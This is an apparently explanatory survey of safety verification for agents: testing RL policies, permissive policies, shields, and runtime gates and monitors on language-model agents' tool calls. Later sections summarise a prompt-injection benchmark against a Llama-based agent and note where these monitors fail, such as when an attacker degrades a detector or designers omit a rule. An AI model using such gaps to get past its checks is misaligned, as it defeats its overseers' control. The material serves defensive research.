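The upper and lower bounds become equal once the manager knows the decision in every state that the policy can reach, because the model then contains the same induced Markov chain that a full evaluation would build. For a robot that takes the long route, one answer about the route is enough to make both bounds 0.98.

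The narrower bounds assume that the agent always takes the same action in a given state. If it brakes on its first visit to a patch but continues on later visits, a single answer rules out the policy it actually follows, and the new bounds may be wrong. If the agent chooses at random and the manager knows the probabilities, she can replace the actions in that state with a single action that mixes their outcomes in the same proportions. In either case, the narrower bounds depend on this agent, so a software update can invalidate them, but the original bounds of 0.70 and 0.98 still hold.

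### Choosing which decisions to check

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, turned this idea into a testing method for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error. They call it importance-driven testing. It needs an MDP of the environment, a required safety level $\delta$, and a memoryless deterministic policy that the software can query in any state. It then repeats four steps:

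1. Compute the worst-case and best-case bounds for every state of the current model.
2. Mark a state as safe if its worst-case bound is at least $\delta$, and as a failure if its best-case bound is below $\delta$.
3. Stop if the gap is below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$ in every state, or if the query budget has run out.
4. Rank the states, query the policy in the $m$ highest-ranked ones, and delete the actions it does not choose there.

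The stopping rule in step 3 is

$$\max_s\,\bigl[p_{\text{best}}(s) - p_{\text{worst}}(s)\bigr] < \varepsilon$$

The ranking in step 4 measures how much a single decision can matter:

$$\mathrm{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\,\bigl[p_{\text{best}}(s,a) - p_{\text{best}}(s,a')\bigr], \qquad p_{\text{best}}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,p_{\text{best}}(s')$$

The rank of a state $s$ is the difference in safety between the safest and the most dangerous action in $s$ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Once every rank is zero, no remaining decision affects safety, so the two bounds are equal.

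For the delivery robot, suppose the required level is 0.90 and the software makes two queries per round. At the start, the best-case value is 0.98 for the long route and 0.95 for the short route, so the rank is 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03. On each patch, the rank is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the software queries the patches first.

| State | Rank in round 1 | Bounds after round 1 | Rank in round 2 | Final verdict |
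|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.03 | 0.825 to 0.98 | 0.155 | Failure |
| Patch A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | Safe |
| Patch B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Failure |

The start's rank rises to 0.155 because the short route is now known to be more dangerous for this robot. In round 2, the software finds that the robot takes the short route, and the start fails as well. The search works backwards from a bad decision to the earlier decisions that lead to it.

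Pranger and colleagues call their choice of tests optimal because it always picks the states most critical for safety. But their ranking of states ignores how likely the agent is to reach each one, which suits their aim of reaching a verdict for every state as a possible starting point. A manager who cares only about runs from the initial state could have rejected the robot after two queries instead of three.

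### A grid, a drone and a ski slope

Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a grid of 7 × 7 squares with a pool of lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent can face four ways, which gives 196 states, and the agent had to avoid the lava with probability 1. For a policy trained from a single starting position, the software needed five rounds and 33 queries to classify every state, finding 145 safe states and 51 failures. The failures include any state in which no policy could have met the requirement. When the software chose its queries at random but still recomputed the bounds, it had to query nearly every state on average. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, took one round and was safe in every state where safety was possible.

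The drone task had 25,517 states. The drone had to reach a goal in gusty wind and, with probability at least 0.95, avoid buildings and stay within the permitted area. Pranger and colleagues tested five policies from earlier work that had been designed to be safe, one for each of five noise levels. The policies for the three lowest levels were safe in every state where that was possible. At a noise level of 0.75, the software found 15 states in which the policy was unsafe although a safe policy existed. At the highest level, 1.0, it found 775 such states.

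In the drone test with the least noise, the method took about 270 seconds, compared with about 1,790 seconds for random queries. The queries themselves took only about 0.02 seconds. The method was faster mainly because it recalculated the bounds fewer times. It still has to build and solve the full MDP. A tool such as COOL-MC avoids this by following one policy.

Using fewer queries would matter much more if the agent were a language model. At DeepSeek-R1's speed in the Frozen Lake test by Gross and colleagues, 196 queries would take about two days and 33 about eight hours.

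The third experiment used the Atari game Skiing, which had about 2.2 million states, each defined by the skier's position, tilt and speed. The skier had to avoid trees and poles with probability 1 over 200 steps. Testing every important state would have been slow, so the software grouped similar ones into clusters and tested 20% of the states in each cluster by running the agent from each one for a number of steps. If any test in a cluster failed, the software marked the whole cluster as unsafe. Otherwise, it marked the whole cluster as safe.

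Grouping states into clusters of 25 on average cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Larger clusters saved fewer tests, because one failure marked more states as unsafe and led to more testing around them. The policy avoided collisions unless the run began too close to an obstacle.

With clustering, a "safe" verdict is no longer proven, because it depends on the agent behaving alike in similar states. Without clustering, the verdict holds for the model even in states the software never queried, because the worst-case bound is calculated using the most dangerous action there. If a cluster of 25 states contains one where the policy fails, five tests will miss it 80% of the time. The software then treats that state as a safe end point, which can also make the worst-case bounds of earlier states too high. The best-case bounds can be wrong too, because a failed cluster may include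 states where the policy is safe.

### What followed

Pranger and colleagues knew of no earlier model-based method for testing such policies with a formal criterion of completeness. Later testing papers have had other goals. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which cites their work, looks for tests that work for more than one policy. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the locations of earlier failures to choose the next test, assuming that failures lie close together. It treats the agent as a black box, which suits systems that nobody has modelled, but passed tests then prove nothing about the situations that weren't tested.

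Neural network verification might replace clustering. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes software that can prove, without a model of the environment, that a network won't choose an unsafe action for any input in a given region. An evaluator could use such a proof to rule out that action in thousands of states at once, and the bounds would remain valid. Exact proofs can take exponentially longer as the network grows, but faster approximate methods exist.

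Partly fixed policies are also useful for designing an agent. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) searches for the best policy that fits in a small decision tree. It computes the best value that a family of trees could reach, then either discards the family or splits it into two smaller ones and repeats the calculation.

### Policies that allow several actions

A proof that the robot never continues on A, or a rule that forbids it, leaves the other decisions open. The result is a permissive policy, which gives each state $s$ a non-empty set $\tau(s)$ of allowed actions. Its bounds are the lowest and highest safety probabilities over every way of choosing among the allowed actions. Existing methods can compute these bounds, because deleting the disallowed actions leaves an ordinary MDP. The bounds apply to an agent only if it takes only allowed actions, whether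 by design or because something forces it to.

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, look for permissive policies that meet a requirement whichever allowed actions the agent takes. In their example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most five moves on average while a second robot gets in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the policy can allow both. If one becomes unavailable during the run, the robot can use the other without a new analysis.

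They charge a penalty for each forbidden action and look for the permissive policy with the lowest total, a problem they prove to be NP-hard. The solution depends on how the penalties are set. Suppose the delivery robot must be safe with probability at least 0.90. Forbidding only the short route leaves five of its six actions and a worst-case bound of 0.98, but four of those five are reactions on patches that the robot never reaches. Allowing both routes and only the right reaction on each patch leaves four actions and a bound of 0.95. Equal penalties would select the first solution because it forbids fewer actions. A manager who needs fast deliveries would want the second, and could get it by setting a high penalty for forbidding the short route.

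An agent can be allowed fewer choices when transition probabilities are less certain. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, require the guarantee to hold for every allowed choice and every transition probability within given ranges. In their example, a robot can move fast or at medium speed and must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. It may use either speed if the transition probabilities may be off by 0.05, but only the fast move is allowed if they may be off by 0.1.

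The agent who makes the open choices can also be a person. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) proposed giving doctors a set of nearly optimal treatments, so they could consider side effects, cost or a patient's wishes. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) apply this idea to high blood pressure. Any single choice may do the patient little harm, but small losses add up over the years, so they bound the total loss over every sequence of allowed choices and every forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol in their model. They set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, where 1 is a year in full health. Their method could offer alternatives within this limit to 93.6% of about 32 million adults who had more than one suitable treatment. When it ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, its recommendations met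 the limit for only 0.2%.

*COOL-MC* derives a permissive policy from a learned one. Suppose that a state consists of a feature $i$, such as a taxi's fuel level, and everything else, $q$. The user divides the values of $i$ into groups, and the tool allows every action that the policy $\pi$ would take for some value in the same group $G(i)$:

$$\tau(q,i) = \bigcup_{k \in G(i)} \{\pi(q,k)\}$$

For example, if a taxi's gauge cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the taxi may take any action at level 8 that the policy chooses at any of those three levels. Storm then computes the best and worst cases over all such choices. The bounds were closer together when each group of indistinguishable levels was smaller. This method needs more queries than evaluating the policy alone, but its bounds also apply to a taxi with a poor gauge.

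The same calculation shows which robots depend on their sensors. The delivery robot's learned policy brakes on both patches, so confusing them doesn't change what it does. A robot that takes the short route and reacts correctly on both patches is safe with probability 0.95, but if it may confuse the patches, the bounds on that probability are 0.70 and 0.95.

### Rule lists written by language models

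*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, October 2026) uses permissive policies to check plans written by language models. In its main task, a robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while an obstacle patrols part of it. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. For example, it must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way to each with probability at least 0.7.

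The language model writes an ordered list of rules based on human-defined features, such as whether a move brings the robot closer to the next goal or risks slipping into the obstacle's path. In each state, the first rule that allows any action determines which actions are allowed. If no rule applies, every action is allowed. A rule list is therefore a permissive policy on any map, including maps the model has never seen. PRISM computes the worst case for each requirement over all the choices the list allows. If every worst case meets its threshold, any controller that follows the list meets all the thresholds, even if it uses memory or chooses at random.

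If a list fails on a training map, the software gives the language model the place where runs most often go wrong, the rule responsible, and the allowed action that led to the worst case. It never includes the best action, so that the model has to find a general rule. In one case, the worst-case probability of avoiding the obstacle was 0.187 because a rule allowed a downward move that could slip into the obstacle. The model corrected the rule by excluding all risky moves. The software runs several such conversations, repairs the best lists with small edits, and sets an order of preference among the allowed actions. The final list keeps only the first allowed action in that order, so the published results come close to ordinary evaluations of single policies.

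Arya and colleagues wrote or trained each controller on small maps and tested it on new ones of up to 20 × 20 squares. The table gives the average share of new maps on which PRISM verified every requirement:

| Controller | Random maps | Maps with a common layout |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
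| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees with the same features | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Decision trees without them | 1.2% | 0% |

The features account for more than half of the lead over the last row on random maps. Feedback on what had gone wrong also helped. When Claude Haiku 5.5 started over each time without it, its share on random maps fell to 77.0%.

In the computer game Pac-Man, the highest permitted risk of capture by a ghost was 0.56, and no controller of any kind passed in games longer than 20 steps. The test was strict, since at 50 steps even the best possible policy's risk is only 0.009 below the threshold. At 100 steps, PRISM could not build the full model, but it could check the part that the rule lists allow, which has 14.1 million states. Fixing decisions can therefore make a model small enough to check, as well as narrow its bounds.

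Checking a stored rule list on a new map took a median of 2.7 seconds, while computing a new policy for that map took 15 to 103 times as long. Writing a list took about 13 minutes, so using one saved time overall after about nine maps of 10 × 10 squares, or three of 14 × 14. In three sequences of 12 maps each, three stored lists covered about 85% of the maps, and new lists covered most of the rest.

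These guarantees assume that each map's model is exact. An engineer who doubts the slipping probabilities could check the same lists on an interval MDP, as Huynh and colleagues do for their permissive policies. Some lists that now pass narrowly would then fail.

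## Can restricting an agent's actions raise the worst case?

Suppose the site manager installs a device that blocks each delivery robot's wrong reactions, which are continuing on patch A and braking on patch B. The worst-case bound rises from 0.70 to 0.95 for every robot she admits, although she knows nothing about their software.

Blocking an action, like checking a decision, removes policies from the model, so the bounds can move closer together but not further apart. A badly chosen restriction can still do harm. For example, blocking the long route would lower the best-case bound from 0.98 to 0.95 and leave the worst-case bound at 0.70.

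A shield is a mechanism that checks each action an agent proposes, whatever policy the agent follows, and either passes it on or replaces it with an allowed one. It can enforce a permissive policy, or let the allowed actions depend on what has already happened in the run. The worst-case bound with the shield holds only if the agent can act only through the shield and the model includes every action.

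### Classical shields

The earliest shields were for requirements that permit no risk. Such a shield allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves the agent able to avoid harm with certainty. The agent therefore stays in safe states for the whole run. The shield also never blocks an action by an agent that would have run no risk anyway.

At the delivery site, every route carries some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, published by Heck, Macák and colleagues in May 2026, extends the classical shield to such cases by allowing only the safest actions in each state. For the robot, the safest actions are taking the long route, braking on A and continuing on B. The worst-case bound becomes 0.98, but the robot has no choices left, so the shield in effect controls it.

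### Limits on single actions

A looser kind, the δ-shield, lets each action raise the risk by a limited factor. Let $r(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ the lowest it can achieve after taking action $a$ there. The shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le r(s)$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

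This does not guarantee any limit on risk over the whole run. In an example based on one by Heck and colleagues, an agent goes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can work carefully, without risk, or hastily, with a 0.1 probability of harm. The third stage always carries a risk of 0.1. If the overall limit is 0.2, the agent can be hasty once, for a total risk of 0.19, but not twice, which brings the total to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. The δ-shield allows haste both times because each hasty choice raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, which is less than double, and the shield does not count the risk the agent has already taken.

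Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out another weakness of comparing actions with the safest one available: even the safest action may be very dangerous. They use a fixed limit instead and allow an action only if $r(s,a) \le \lambda$. Whatever the agent chooses among the allowed actions, they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{harm within } n \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

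This limit grows quickly with the number of steps. To keep it below 0.05 for 100 steps, the designer would have to set $\lambda$ to about 0.0005.

The proof also assumes that the shield always allows at least one action. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the shield lets the delivery robot take the short route, since the risk is exactly 0.05 if the robot reacts correctly on the patches. But the lowest achievable risk on either patch is 0.1, so the shield blocks both reactions there. Half of all runs on the short route would end with the robot stuck on a patch, waiting for a person to take over. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shield always allows an action and gives a worst-case bound of 0.95.

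A shield may also rely on a wrong estimate of the agent's state. Scarbro and colleagues have the perception software report a set of possible states, which contains the true one with a chosen probability, and allow only actions that are acceptable in all of them. In simulations of an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway by camera, this reduced the risk compared with a shield that used a single estimate. It can also leave an agent with no allowed action. When $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, no reaction is acceptable on both patch A and patch B, so the delivery robot has no allowed reaction if it cannot tell them apart.

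### Why no shield can do everything

A manager wants a shield that keeps every robot within her risk limit and does not interfere with any robot that already meets it. A classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state model has no shield that does both.

In the delivery robot example, suppose the manager requires a safety probability of at least 0.80. On the short route, a robot that reacts wrongly on only one patch passes with 0.825, while a robot that reacts wrongly on both fails with 0.70. But each run visits at most one patch, so no single run can show a robot reacting wrongly on both.

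A shield that never interferes with a robot that passes must allow continuing on A, because one such robot continues on A and reacts correctly on B. It must also allow braking on B, because another robot that passes brakes on B and reacts correctly on A. When the robot with both faults takes the short route, reaches A and proposes to continue, the shield receives the same input as it would from the first of these robots, so it must allow the action. It must allow braking on B for the same reason, so it never changes the actions of the robot with both faults.

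The shield would need information about what the robot would have done on the patch it did not reach. The manager could get this information by querying the software, as in importance-driven testing, but she would have to query every new version. A shield that works for any agent cannot depend on this information.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises, each with different assumptions about the parts of a policy not observed in the current run.

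The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much risk the agent's choices have contributed so far:

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\,r(s_k,a_k) - r(s_k)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the run's history up to step $k$. The shield intervenes once this sum exceeds the permitted risk minus the unavoidable risk. For the robot, that threshold is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. As before, the short route contributes 0.03 and a wrong reaction contributes 0.125. The sum for a single run is therefore at most 0.155, so the shield allows the wrong reaction on either patch. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but here it blocks nothing, so the worst case stays at 0.70.

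The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent will act as badly as possible everywhere else. A robot that proposes the short route might react wrongly on both patches, so the shield sends it along the long route. Every robot then meets the limit, but the shield also overrules a robot that would have reacted correctly on both patches.

A saturated shield guarantees the limit but could not allow any other policy without breaking that guarantee. One such shield allows the wrong reaction on A and blocks it on B, and another does the reverse. The manager has to choose which error to allow, perhaps based on which action is more useful for deliveries.

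For robots that do not choose at random, the results are as follows:

| Shield | Short route | Wrong reaction on A | Wrong reaction on B | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 0.70 |
| Saturated (one of several) | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | 0.825 |
| Blocking both wrong reactions | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | 0.95 |
| Classical or pessimistic | Blocked | Not reached | Not reached | 0.98 |

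If robots choose actions at random and the shield has access to the probabilities they use, the pessimistic and saturated shields can be slightly more permissive. Their worst-case bound then falls to 0.80, which still meets the requirement.

### Building a shield from past runs

A saturated shield always exists, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a complete one. They start with the classical shield and go through a log of what an agent tried to do, allowing each choice only if the worst case over everything allowed would still meet the limit. The order matters because a useless choice early in the log can use up risk that a useful later one needs.

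The shield can also grow between the agent's runs, but not during one. An update during a run could allow the wrong reaction on A in runs that reach A and the wrong reaction on B in runs that reach B. Each decision would look safe by itself, but the robot would be back at 0.70.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a battery-powered device, in models with 15 to about 87,000 states. The table shows the probability of harm for agents that ignored safety and, in brackets, the share of their proposed actions that each shield allowed. The δ-shield here limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount instead of a factor.

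| Task and permitted risk | No shield | Classical | δ-shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone task, 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Large drone task, 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |
| Battery device, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) |

The shields built from logs were far more permissive than the classical ones in the drone tasks and always stayed within the limit. In the large drone task, the δ-shield was even more permissive and also stayed within the limit, but without a guarantee that it would. The pessimistic shield was as strict as the classical one in practice, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the δ-shield.

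A shield that grew between runs was only slightly less permissive than one built from a complete log, so a designer doesn't need to collect data beforehand. In most cases, the log-based shields were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. They could check more than 1,000 actions per second and needed less than 500 MB of extra memory. Versions that ignored the history were often much stricter.

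### Learning within a guaranteed limit

An agent that learns by trial and error also needs protection during training, when its policy changes constantly. The training shield in the sepsis study replaced every suboptimal treatment with an optimal one, which left the network little to discover. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) instead limit the agent's total risk and let it decide where to take risks within that limit.

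They add a number $q$ to each state, the highest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from there. It begins at the overall limit. Whenever the agent acts, it must also assign an allowance $q(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge r(s')$$

The agent cannot allocate more risk than it has, and it must allocate to each next state at least the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from that state.

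With a limit of 0.20, a robot that takes the short route can assign allowances of 0.6 to patch A and 0.2 to patch B, since 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.20. It is then allowed to continue on A, which carries a risk of 0.6, but it is not allowed to brake on B, which carries the same risk. The robot has to choose which of these errors to permit before it knows which patch it will reach.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent now reveals part of its plan for situations that the run may never reach. However, existing software does not assign allowances, so it must be modified to use the method.

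Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the extended model meets the limit, and that the best policy in the extended model earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit in the original one. The software uses upper bounds on $r(s')$ from interval iteration, which keeps the guarantee but may slightly reduce the reward.

The experiments compared shielded agents with ordinary PPO and with two learning algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, that are designed to respect a risk limit but don't guarantee it. The tasks were managing a video buffer, crossing grids with bombs or lava, and playing Pac-Man, with permitted risks of 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training and testing, and earned significantly more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in every task. They learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary PPO, and much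 more slowly when crossing the lava, where the direct path was too risky and they had to find another.

The guarantee holds only if the parts of the model that affect safety are known before training starts. For Pac-Man, the researchers could leave out the coins, but the remaining model still had more than 100,000 states.

### Gates on tool calls

A language-model agent acts mostly through tool calls, which are requests to other software to send a payment, change a booking or delete a file. A program can check each call before it runs, so a shield is possible even when the transition probabilities are unknown.

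*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, October 2026) presents software that turns an organisation's written rules into such a gate. A language model translates sentences from the rules into simple conditions, such as "block a cancellation unless the user has confirmed it". Ordinary code then checks whether each condition can work. For an online shop, the model had turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating users, so no conversation could have begun. Without these checks, eight of 14 rules for an airline and three of five for the shop would have been unusable.

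The gate uses no language model while the agent works. It bases each decision on the proposed call, the results of earlier calls and the user's own messages, and ignores the agent's claims about what the user wants.

On simulated customer service tasks, Yu and colleagues measured how many of the agent's bookings, cancellations and other changes broke the written rules, using a separate set of hand-written rules to check. With an agent based on Gemma 4 26B, the share fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. They then gave the airline's gate, unchanged, to an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B. Its share fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, though the second figure is a rough estimate because the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. The share of tasks it completed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. A forbidden change usually ruins an airline task, so an agent stopped in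 time can still complete it.

On a benchmark of attacks that use outside text to try to take over the agent, attacks on the Llama agent succeeded in 14% to 61% of runs without the gate, depending on the kind of work. With the gate, attacks succeeded through a harmful call in 0% to 1.4% of runs. Some runs still included unwanted payments or deletions that the gate's rules permitted. The benchmark has no rules of its own, so Yu and colleagues had to write them.

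A call that the gate refuses does not run, whichever model made it. But the violation rates were measured on two particular agents, and another agent could do worse under the same rules. The protection also depends on the text being translated into rules completely and accurately. More than half of the shop's remaining violations were of two sentences that the software had not turned into rules, and one airline rule refused cabin upgrades that the document allows.

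The gate also cost some usefulness. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemma agent completed when there was no attack:

| Kind of work | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, files and calendar | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Many of the rules allow an agent to write only to people or pages that the user has named. This restricts payments only slightly, but in team messaging the agent's job is often to act on names and links it finds in other messages. The rules treat these the same as names and links from an attacker.

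### A safety proof for every action

Wu, Zhang and colleagues aim for a mathematical guarantee in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (May 2026). The agent must submit each action as a structured message. A program translates the message into logic, and a solver checks whether the action is consistent with the current state and a fixed list of safety conditions, such as "the day's transfers total at most 500". The state includes the running total, so the condition limits a series of payments as well as each individual one.

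Every state the agent can reach provably satisfies the conditions. The starting state satisfies them. If the solver rejects an action, the state doesn't change, and if it accepts one, the next state also satisfies them. This holds at every step, whatever the model proposes, so the worst-case bound on the probability of satisfying the conditions is 1.

This check covers only the next step, which is enough because refusing a transfer leaves the account unchanged. A robot sliding across bad ground has no such harmless option, so its shield must also check what could happen later.

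The proof assumes that every action goes through the check, that the agent cannot change the conditions, and that each action has exactly the effects listed in its formal description. Wu and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the written conditions hold. If the designers forget a condition, an agent can do harm while satisfying all the others.

In a small transfer task with agents based on five language models, the solver blocked every forbidden sequence and no permitted one. When a language model judged the same kinds of action, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision and the judge about 15 seconds. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the method, and they did not measure how much useful work it would block across a wide range of tasks. One of their conditions bars an agent from the public internet for the rest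 of its session once it has read confidential data, which would stop harmless searches too. They consider the method better suited to a short list of absolute prohibitions than to general business rules.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Some rules depend on facts that software can only estimate, such as whether a file contains personal data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (June 2026), Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent's next action breaks such a rule.

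In their example, an agent removes sensitive passages from file A, merges the result with file B and wants to send it to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the tool that removes passages fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, sensitive data remain from A with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file is sensitive with probability

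$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$$

But the tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains. In general, the probability that two events both occur is at most the smaller of their probabilities, and the probability that at least one occurs is at most their sum. Sensitive data from A could therefore remain with probability 0.1, and the merged file could be sensitive with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks files with a risk of 0.3 or more would send this one if it assumed the events were independent.

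Computing the exact worst case takes exponential time because the software has to consider every combination of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the resulting bound is never below the exact worst case, though it may be above it.

The tests used recorded command sequences short enough to compute the exact answer, with made-up error rates for the detectors. The method blocked every sequence whose worst-case risk was above the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were justified. With a limit of 0.2, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% of the risky sequences in one benchmark and 88% in the other. The new method took about a quarter of a second on average. These tests show that the calculation works, but they don't measure how often real agents would leak data or how many of their tasks the monitor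 would interrupt.

The calculation is the same whichever model chose the commands. It relies on correct descriptions of what each tool does and on error rates, which an engineer can estimate from test data with the Clopper–Pearson method. The limit would no longer hold if an attacker could make the detector fail more often than estimated.

Usefulness suffers most in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the upper bound on the risk is 1, because each file might be sensitive in a different 5% of cases. The monitor would then block the merged file at any limit below 1, unless an engineer could show how the risks are related. The risk would be 0.64 if they were independent, and only 0.05 if all 20 files came from the same source and were always either all sensitive or all harmless.
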